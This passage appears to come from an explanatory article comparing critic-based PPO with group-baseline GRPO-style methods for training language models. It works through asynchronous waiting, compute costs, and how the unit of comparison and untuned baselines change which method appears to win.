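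Waiting for the slowest response in a group is mainly a problem in asynchronous training. In synchronous training, the whole batch must finish before the update, so processors sit idle with or without groups, as *Li²SAO* describes. Suppose an asynchronous system updates the policy every two minutes, and 90% of responses take 5 minutes and 10% take 30. In a group of eight, a fast response has a 52% chance of waiting 25 minutes for a slow one, during which the policy changes about 12 times. A method with one response per prompt can use the fast response immediately. Slow responses are equally outdated with either method, and the critic also has to keep up with the changing policy.

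### How the unit of comparison changes the winner

A critic as large as the policy roughly doubles the arithmetic per token. Generating a token takes one forward pass, and training on it takes about as much arithmetic as three more. The critic adds one pass for its prediction and the equivalent of three for its training. Shan and colleagues' estimates imply a similar ratio of 1.8 between PPO and GRPO. The running time increases by less because generation often takes up most of a step, since it produces one token at a time and uses the hardware inefficiently.

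Suppose training with a critic reaches a given accuracy after 300 steps, and training with a group baseline reaches it after 400. Both use 1,000 responses per step. Responses average 10,000 tokens and steps take 14 minutes with the critic, compared with 8,000 tokens and 10 minutes without it.

| Measure | With a critic | With a group baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| Tokens | 3.0 billion | 3.2 billion |
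| Time | 70 hours | 67 hours |
| Relative arithmetic | 5.4 | 3.2 |

Training with a critic is clearly ahead when measured by responses and slightly ahead by tokens, but slightly behind by time and clearly behind by arithmetic. In real comparisons, changing the measure can also favour the critic. SPPO's lead over GRPO, for example, is small in final accuracy but large in hours of training. VinePPO beat PPO on time even though its steps were slower.

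Like the BPCO experiments, the SAO comparison used the same number of responses with and without a critic, but didn't account for the extra computing resources the critic needs. Hou and colleagues also plotted accuracy against training steps rather than hours, although faster training is one of the main arguments for asynchronous systems.

### Small models and unpublished training

Most public information about whether developers use critics comes from companies that release their models' weights, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The developers of the strongest closed models publish little about their training, so outsiders cannot tell whether they use critics. The published choices are weak evidence about accuracy, since a developer may choose GRPO because it is simpler or because a second network would not fit on the hardware.

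The controlled comparisons do give details, but SPPO, VIMPO and EVPO were tested on models with at most 7 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics. SAO used a larger model that activates only about 3 billion parameters per token. EVPO's results suggest that tests on mathematics may understate how much a critic helps in training agents, but those results come from simple environments and a 3-billion-parameter model.

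In all four papers, the new method also outperformed the baseline, though other researchers had often gotten better results with that baseline. In the SPPO experiments, PPO left the smaller model slightly worse than before training, while Hu and colleagues trained models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with PPO and saw steady improvement. In the SAO experiments, changing GRPO's clipping rule raised its BeyondAIME score by 16 points, four times the difference between the improved GRPO and SAO. A comparison with an untuned baseline can therefore easily show a large effect that the critic did not cause.

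Combining results from different papers does not solve this. Zhang checked 42 papers on credit assignment for details such as whether the methods had equal budgets, but chose not to rank the methods because the experiments differed too much. A fairer test would train the same large model on long agent tasks with and without a critic, tune both methods equally well, give each the same hardware for the same number of hours, and repeat every run several times.
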